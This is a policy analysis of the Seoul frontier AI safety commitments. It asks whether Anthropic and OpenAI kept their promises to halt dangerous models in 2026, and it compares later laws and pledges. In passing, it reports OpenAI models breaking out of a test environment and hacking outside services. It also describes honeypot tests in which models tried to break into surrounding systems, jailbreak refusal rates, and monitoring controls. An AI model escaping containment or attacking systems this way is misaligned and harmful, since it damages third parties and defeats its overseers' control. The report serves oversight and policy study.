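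Williams and Freund had mixed views. At first they reacted rather negatively, mainly because dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on closer reading. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it would not follow in practice. They thought the alternatives were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise and then use the exception.

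They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They also argued that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, the obvious solution. And they feared that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Their case for honesty is strong, but it justifies announcing the change more than making it. Anthropic could have been equally honest about a narrower promise, such as stopping if it judged a model's own risk to be extreme, whatever its rivals were doing.

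### Whether version 3.0 breaches the pledge

Anthropic has not withdrawn from the Seoul commitments. Its Transparency Hub page on voluntary commitments, updated on 23 July 2026, cites them under five headings, including safety frameworks, risk assessments and public reports. None of these passages mentions the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be mitigated. The closest statement is that Anthropic will add safeguards when models reach certain thresholds. Version 3.0 does not refer to Seoul, although version 2.0 did.

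Mowshowitz's complaint is about the promises Anthropic made in its own policy. Gallagher recalls that the major US developers promised world leaders in Seoul that they would maintain and adhere to their safety frameworks. She cites version 3.0 as an example of a company changing its rules, but does not accuse Anthropic of breaching the pledge.

The strongest argument that Anthropic is in breach rests on the sentence before the pledge, which requires a company's processes to let it proceed only if residual risks would stay below its thresholds. Anthropic's process no longer includes that condition. Suppose Anthropic estimates that a new model, even with every available safeguard, poses twice the risk it considers acceptable, and that a rival is about to release something similar. Paragraph IV requires Anthropic's process to stop the model, but version 3.0 lets the company proceed if it explains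 in a Risk Report that the benefits outweigh the risk and gets approval from its board and its trust.

The pledge is about conduct, so rewriting a policy does not in itself break it. Anthropic would break it by developing or deploying a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. But signatories also "commit" to the pledge, without conditions about competitors. It is hard to see how a company can remain committed to stopping alone after writing that it cannot commit to the necessary safeguards alone.

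Anthropic's best defence is the preamble to the Seoul commitments, under which companies' approaches "may evolve" if the companies announce the changes publicly and give their reasons. Anthropic published the new policy, a detailed explanation and a log of changes on the day the policy took effect. That is probably enough on the permissive reading of the preamble, which lets a signatory replace even the pledge. A strict reader could object that Anthropic explained why it was changing its own policy but never told the public that it was changing how it would meet the Seoul commitments.

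On the middle reading, a signatory may revise the pledge only because of something it has learned about risks or safeguards. Most of Anthropic's reasons do not meet this condition, because the political climate and the behaviour of rivals are not scientific findings. The ambiguity of the tests is a scientific finding, and it would justify new thresholds or a different standard of evidence, but not letting a company proceed when it knows that the risk is too high.

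The remaining finding is that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic has learned something about safeguards, but this is exactly the situation the pledge covers. A promise to stop if mitigations "cannot be applied" would be meaningless if a company could drop it after finding that it cannot apply them.

Anthropic still publishes capability thresholds and what it thinks would keep risk low at each of them, but it now reserves the right to do less than that. It has not described this as a change to its thresholds, though it could argue that it is only that. The Seoul commitments let it choose its thresholds, and a threshold could in principle take account of benefits, or of the risk that rivals' models already pose.

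Version 3.0 therefore seems to break the promise about processes, unless one accepts the permissive reading, but not yet the promise to stop. If Anthropic does break the promise to stop, outsiders may be more likely to notice than under the old policy, because the company has promised to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

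## Models that reached a danger threshold in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each reached one of their own danger thresholds in 2026, and neither gave up a model as a result. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra, then its next frontier model, for several weeks because Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. It then prepared the model for release with new safeguards. Anthropic declared in November that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but its rewritten policy did not require it to stop anything. Earlier in the year, it had limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to organisations doing defensive security work.

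### OpenAI slows down Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below.

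OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights, and continued the rest. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

In a separate incident in July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was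 still on hold.

The run resumed on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

| What stopped | Main reason | How long | What let it resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, including some training of Astra | The July break-in | Two weeks | More secure training environments, wider monitoring and stricter alignment requirements |
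| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security controls | Possible Critical capability | From 7 August; a significant number of jobs were still on hold on 18 August | Moving each job into an environment that met the controls |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Concern about the security of training and the model's alignment | Until 28 August; OpenAI gave no start date | New safety and security requirements for the run |
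| Release of Astra | Possible Critical capability | At least from 7 August to 1 September | Safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model |

On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It gave no release date for Astra then, but later released the model to the public. By November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, second on its index of leading models.

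OpenAI's new safeguards require computing power as well as time. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

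In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, but it has two defences. First, in August it had not yet classed Astra as Critical and had only declined to rule that out. Second, the framework requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards before continuing, not to finish them, and by 7 August it was already describing the controls it wanted.

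The first defence would set a dangerous precedent, because a company could avoid ever having to halt by leaving its assessment open until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI did not exploit this gap fully, since it treated Astra as potentially Critical from the first day and applied its strictest security to the model three weeks before the final classification.

The second defence is better, but it makes the promise much weaker than it sounds. A company could write an adequate standard in an afternoon and continue any work that already met it.

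OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls. This resembles what the Seoul commitments require in the sentence before the pledge, which allows further development only if the company assesses that residual risks would stay below its thresholds. The pledge itself would have required more only if no available safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds. If "cannot" in the pledge also covers cases where safeguards are not ready yet, the pledge arguably applied to the paused work for a few weeks, and OpenAI complied by pausing it.

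A more serious objection is that OpenAI learned Astra might be Critical only after training it, when some of the controls it wanted for such a model were not yet in place. OpenAI had promised in its 2023 framework to act on forecasts instead.

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework. It wanted an approach that covered the whole of training and that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The changes it described were additions, such as earlier monitoring and stronger evidence of alignment during training, and on 1 September it still judged Astra under the existing framework. The timing raises suspicion, because OpenAI announced the revision just as a model was reaching the framework's limits. The most important question is whether the revised version will keep the promise to halt.

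### The evidence on Astra's danger and safeguards

OpenAI's evidence that Astra was Critical was strong but covered only part of what the threshold describes. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two unreported flaws.

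OpenAI then worked with experts to test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack on the browser that could run commands on a computer once the user opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and these results cover only a few, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short and left it at High. Critics of the pledge in 2024 expected companies to use vague thresholds this way. OpenAI instead decided against its commercial interest, at least in classifying the model.

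Its safeguards address two dangers. The first is that someone uses Astra for an attack. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would clearly not have been enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past them, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time, though repeated attempts are not really independent. OpenAI also has further filters behind the refusals and stricter rules for accounts it considers risky.

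The second danger is that Astra itself does something nobody authorised. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which give a model a very hard task and a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but Astra's true rate may not be zero, since even zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. OpenAI left further details of its alignment testing to the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release.

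OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It gave no probability, so outsiders could not compare the remaining risk with a numerical limit. It also made the decision itself. In August, it had promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing Astra, but it did not say they could block the release.

OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned other users that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

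None of OpenAI's three posts mentions the Seoul commitments. OpenAI explained all its decisions about Astra by citing its own framework and what it had learned from the July break-in.

### Anthropic meets its threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing and explains what the threshold means.

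The declaration relied on the part of the definition that applies when Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic distinguishes this from a doubling of its researchers' productivity. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

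One day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model and the filing covers the overall direction of the company's research.

Anthropic's warnings to investors grew stronger over the two weeks before the declaration. Its first filing, on 26 October, said it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. An amended version on 2 November added that this had happened before and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned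 of the declaration from a document for investors.

#### What the policy required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause, but its policy lists steps the company plans to take at this point. It aims to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic assessments of its models' alignment. It wants its internal testers to become better at finding ways around its release safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.

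Anthropic must report its progress in its Risk Reports, and the declaration makes outside review of those reports more likely. The company promises to delay only in certain scenarios involving competitors. It wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

This was the first practical test of the gap between Anthropic's policy and paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic has not said the risk is unacceptable, so the declaration alone does not break the pledge. A capability threshold can be an early warning, and Anthropic has an argument that its current models are still safe enough to use.

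#### METR's assessment

Five days before the declaration, METR published the most detailed outside evidence on the subject, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked from 12 August to 29 October with internal data on benchmarks, training and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

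The main public measurement of how much Anthropic's AI progress has accelerated uses the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks performance on tasks with checkable answers. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 estimate. Different methods produced values from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

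The policy's threshold, a doubling of the earlier pace, therefore lies well inside METR's range of uncertainty, so the observed data cannot settle whether Anthropic had reached it. This helps explain why the word "expect" mattered so much. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and still rising, a company that waits for proof of a doubling will get it only after the pace has doubled.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the contributions simply add up, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and everything else would have raised the pace to only 1.18 times the old one. AI's share would then easily count as a substantial part of the acceleration. However, METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration,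 and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate may be too high. Anthropic may have tuned its models too closely to the benchmarks, and its relatively slow earlier progress makes any later growth look faster. Much real research is also less well defined than a benchmark task, and AI systems had not yet done major training work independently.

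Outsiders also cannot check the strongest evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the problem the threshold exists to detect. But Anthropic's declaration is based on forecasts, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the topics it could not discuss.

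In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered whether Anthropic should have made its declaration earlier. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures in the private version. METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

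Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough for the gap between 1.97 and 2 to matter, so when the numbers are this close, the decision depends on the company's judgement. METR (2026) had already criticised that judgement in May, finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by early November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's declaration came a few days later, so outside scrutiny may have hastened it, though the filing was also going through rapid revisions for other reasons.

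#### The pause in releases

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had announced a six-week delay to its latest model that month, and the delay was still in effect in early December.

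The pause is a real sacrifice for a company about to sell shares to the public, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), had interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But holding back general release does not address the danger behind the threshold Anthropic had just declared. That danger comes from using AI to speed up research inside the company, which can continue during the pause.

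### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview. According to its Transparency Hub, launch partners in a programme called Project Glasswing use the model in their defensive security work. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

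Anthropic says there that the programme's purpose is defence. A model that finds flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and giving it to defenders first gives them time to make repairs. Anthropic lists the programme among its cybersecurity safeguards, alongside restrictions on uses such as developing ransomware and finding vulnerabilities. It does not say there that Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold or that the model's risks could not be mitigated.

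Probably no threshold in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy applied. The hub lists no cyberattack threshold for the policy and puts cybersecurity among the other risks the company studies. Since the policy had no cybersecurity threshold, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaching one. A second document, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California law and other rules, does cover cyberattacks.

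One of the clearest examples of a developer withholding a powerful model involves a danger for which its main safety framework had no threshold. This is a weakness in the pledge as much as in the policy. OpenAI, by contrast, had a threshold for cybersecurity and used it for Astra.

Anthropic did not link the restriction to Seoul either. The hub cites the Seoul commitments elsewhere, but for cybersecurity safeguards it names only the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and a group called the Trusted Tech Alliance.

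### Four outcomes

A company that finds a model dangerous has four options, which it can combine. Only the last fits the pledge's words "at all".

| Outcome | Cases in 2026 | Relation to the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Delay until mitigated | Parts of Astra's development; OpenAI's largest training run; Anthropic's six-week release delay | Compatible, but the company expects to go ahead |
| Restricted release | Mythos Preview; Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities | Allowed if limiting access keeps the risk below the threshold |
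| Release with safeguards | Astra for general users | Allowed if the safeguards keep the risk below the threshold |
| Abandonment, or a halt with no mitigation in prospect | None of these cases | What the pledge requires when mitigations cannot keep the risk down |

The categories overlap, as with Astra, which OpenAI delayed and then planned to mostly release with safeguards while restricting its most dangerous abilities. Careful developers will probably handle most models this way, because it preserves most of a model's commercial value. OpenAI never presented Astra as a model it might give up. Even during the delay, it said it would eventually release it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

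Press reports from August suggest that no laboratory had publicly abandoned a frontier model over its dangerous capabilities before then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, thought that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down over what its own AI could do. If even a slowdown was new, scrapping a frontier model earlier for the same reason would have been major news. On 19 August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as restricting and slowing some releases, and added that "neither is stopping".

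A company could still cancel a training run after a worrying forecast and never mention it. It might also drop a model for several reasons, such as poor performance, high running costs and danger, and outsiders could not tell whether safety was the deciding one. The public record is therefore more likely to include cases like Astra, in which the company expects to release the model and has a reason to explain the delay.

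### Whether the promises caused the delays

OpenAI's conduct in August suggests that a written promise can slow a company down. OpenAI had defined a Critical capability threshold before it had a model that might reach it, and it tightened its controls within a day of concluding that Astra might have done so. From 7 August, it also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, a broader rule than it applied to its other models. It had to delay research and postpone a valuable product. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution".

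The opposite view is that both companies would have acted the same way without the pledge. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the break-in at other companies' systems, and any business in that position would want to secure its models before a worse incident led to lawsuits or regulation. Customers also might not trust an agent that attacks outside systems. OpenAI itself found its framework too narrow for the problem. Anthropic's release delay also supports this view, since it came nine months after the company had dropped its general promise to pause.

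In response to OpenAI's pause, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, Axios reported on 19 August. Anthropic may have been right, but no outside body compared the two companies' safeguards and decided which of them needed to stop, so much depended on each company's judgement.

Based on the dates, the break-in probably caused the two-week training pause, and the framework probably caused the extra controls on Astra, because OpenAI introduced them immediately after its assessment and said why. OpenAI cited both problems for the largest training run, so their effects there are hard to separate. The framework seems to have worked mainly by making OpenAI decide at a particular moment, while leaving it free to choose how much to stop.

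It is much harder to credit the Seoul pledge for the Astra delay. In December 2023, five months before the summit, OpenAI had already promised to stop developing models whose risk remained critical after mitigation, so it had such a rule without the pledge. The pledge may have made it more awkward for OpenAI to remove the rule when it rewrote its framework in 2025. That would be a useful effect, but there is no sign of it in OpenAI's explanations of the delay.

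## Whether later laws and pledges repeat the promise

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the main laws and pledges following the Seoul commitments that tells a company not to proceed with a model whose risks are too high. California and New York can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, but neither requires that framework to contain a promise to stop. The voluntary texts of late 2026 are mostly about audits, internal controls and human oversight.

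| Text | Does it forbid developing or deploying a model that is too dangerous? | Who judges | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Yes, until the company determines that the risks are acceptable | The company, then the European Commission's AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Only if the company's own framework does | The state attorney general, in court | Up to $1 million per violation |
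| New York's RAISE Act (final version, March 2026) | Only if the company's own framework does | The state attorney general, in court | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| White House Joint Commitment (September 2026) | No such clause reported | Independent auditors and a board-level committee | None announced |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | No, but developers must be able to shut models down | Nobody named for the shutdown promise | None stated |
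| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | No such clause reported | Nobody reported | None reported |

### The EU's rule on proceeding

Companies can use the *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models and deals with "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as a biological attack or a loss of control over AI. Under Commitment 4, a company determines whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and decides on that basis whether to go on developing, selling or using it. Under the stopping rule in Measure 4.2, companies "will only proceed" if the risks "are determined to be acceptable".

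This is close to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, and it settles several points the pledge leaves open. A company that does not know whether its safeguards work must stop, because it has not determined that the risks are acceptable. A company must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Before continuing, it must add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment, so the ban has a defined end. If the model is already on the market, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary".

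Measure 4.2 makes no exception for competitors' behaviour. Other companies' models do affect the Code's security rules, which exempt a model if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

The Code also requires a safety margin, in case tests underestimate a model or people get around its safeguards. The company in the earlier worked example satisfies the pledge, because its threshold is 1 in 1,000 per year and its safeguards cut its model's risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. With a threefold margin, the risk could be no higher than 1 in 3,000, and the company would have to stop until its safeguards removed about 97% of the risk instead of 95%. The Code does not set the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate".

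Each company still sets its own limits, as in Seoul. For the main systemic risks, it must define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain how using them keeps the risk acceptable. Its risk estimates can be rough labels, such as "moderate" or "critical". A company could therefore choose a lax limit, but it would have to defend that choice to a regulator.

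The regulator, the AI Office, receives each company's unredacted framework. Before a model goes on the market, it also receives a report, which must justify proceeding in detail and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. When a company reviews its framework, normally at least once a year, it must list any times it failed to follow the framework. The weak point is that the AI Office might never receive a report on a model that a company keeps for its own use. The stopping rule covers development and use, but the report is due only before a model goes on the market.

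Signing the Code is voluntary, and breaking it is not in itself an offence. But the AI Act is binding, and under it the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses.

A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. None of these duties expressly forbids a company to proceed, although one that released a model with a large unmitigated risk would struggle to show that it had met its duty to mitigate. The explicit promise to stop therefore applies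 only to companies that sign. CSET expects signing to reduce their administrative work and give them more legal certainty, which is a better incentive than Seoul offered. But following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

### Fines for breaking one's own framework

California's SB 53 has no clause like Measure 4.2. Its main obligations apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these companies must write, implement and comply with a safety framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect this penalty.

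SB 53 therefore addresses the complaint that nobody could punish a company for breaking the Seoul pledge, but only for companies that put the pledge into their frameworks. California can fine a company for continuing development after safeguards fail if its framework promised to halt, but a company that promised only to study the problem can continue while doing so. The law's computing-power threshold leaves another gap, because a company might train a dangerous model efficiently enough to stay below it and avoid being covered.

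New York came closer to enacting a ban. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to put safeguards in place against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a model. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, calling this "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. The rule was narrower than the pledge because it covered only deployment. But it was stronger in one respect, because a court could presumably have decided which risks were unreasonable, whereas under the pledge each company decides for itself.

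Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the earlier text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026) describes the result as closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

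The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe how it sets thresholds, applies mitigations, and reviews those mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". But the law does not require that the review be able to block deployment or internal use. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore drop a promise if it explains itself publicly, as under the Seoul preamble, which sets no deadline for the explanation.

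The final act does contain one outright ban on developing or deploying a frontier model, which applies to large developers that have not filed a disclosure statement or paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not cover how dangerous its models are. Failing to file it can cost a developer $1,000 a day.

The act is stricter than some companies' frameworks about discounting risks that rivals' models already pose. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot discount a danger just because a competitor's chatbot already gives the same help. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar rule.

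The maximum state fines are small for companies of this size. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue, and New York's $3 million is 0.03%. The EU's maximum would be $300 million. A company could commit several violations at once, but state fines alone would rarely persuade it to give up a valuable model. The lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent, since the company would have to explain in court why it broke its own rules.

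### Separate documents for the regulators

Both state laws punish a company for breaking its framework, so a company's liability depends on which document counts as the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two documents. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. It called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, which includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

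OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of a Critical model. If only the Governance Framework has legal force, OpenAI could break that promise without risking a fine, unless it made the same promise there too. Its announcement lists what the Governance Framework covers, including risk assessment, mitigation, security, incident response and outside expert input, but the list does not include a promise to stop. The framework probably contains some rule on when to proceed, because the EU Code requires a framework to explain how the company determines whether risks are acceptable.

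The compliance document could matter more for Anthropic, whose main policy now promises a delay only in two scenarios involving competitors. If the document commits the company only to assessing and mitigating risks, California could fine Anthropic for skipping an assessment but not for releasing a model that the company had assessed and found too dangerous.

Keeping two documents may not protect a company completely. New York defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it, so the attorney general could argue that both documents count. New York also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could break that rule if it decided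 not to halt but kept telling the public it would, even if the promise itself was unenforceable.

The separation is defensible because a company that faces a fine for every broken promise will promise less, while a voluntary document lets it commit to more than the law requires. But a regulator will then probably find it hardest to enforce the promises that would cost a company the most, such as a promise to give up a model.

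### The pledges of late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All six had already signed the Seoul commitments. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have a board-level committee review reports on their controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They also agreed to work with "independent auditors" and try to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Korea Herald's *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact* (2026).

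None of these terms specifies what a company must do if an auditor finds that a model is too dangerous. An outside audit would still fill one of the gaps in the Seoul commitments. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In December, its AI task force gave companies until 31 December to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to have internal controls and compliance committees. It is unknown whether missing a deadline would have any consequences, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

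The leaders of nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. It says the Seoul commitments helped lay the groundwork for cooperation but does not repeat the pledge. Developers instead commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). This commitment also covers models still being trained and models that only the developer uses.

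This promise fits the image of a "kill switch" much better than the Seoul pledge did, because it applies to models that are already running. But developers commit only to having the mechanism, so a company could install it, judge a model's risk intolerable and still leave the model on. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of a model whose weights the developer has published.

Another clause could eventually matter more, because it commits the parties to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. If a signatory government adopted a stopping rule, the companies that signed would already have promised to follow it. However, the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign the declaration.

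The Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse reported on 4 December, are even more general. King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences, drafted the text. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to the ten principles, under which they are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and ensure that humans stay in control. A company might have to give up a model to honour the principles, but the reported terms set no threshold for doing so, and it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

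### Proposals to make stopping collective

Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause partly because it thought stopping alone would achieve little. Several proposals in 2026 sought to address this by having companies slow down together. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number soon passed 1,200. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

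They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking to prepare for a possible slowdown, not calling for one now. The letter sets no threshold and commits nobody to stopping. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who signed it, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

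Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice, because racing would then bring less than 3 against a rival that slows down and less than 0 against one that races. But the penalty works only if somebody can detect racing and both companies are subject to it.

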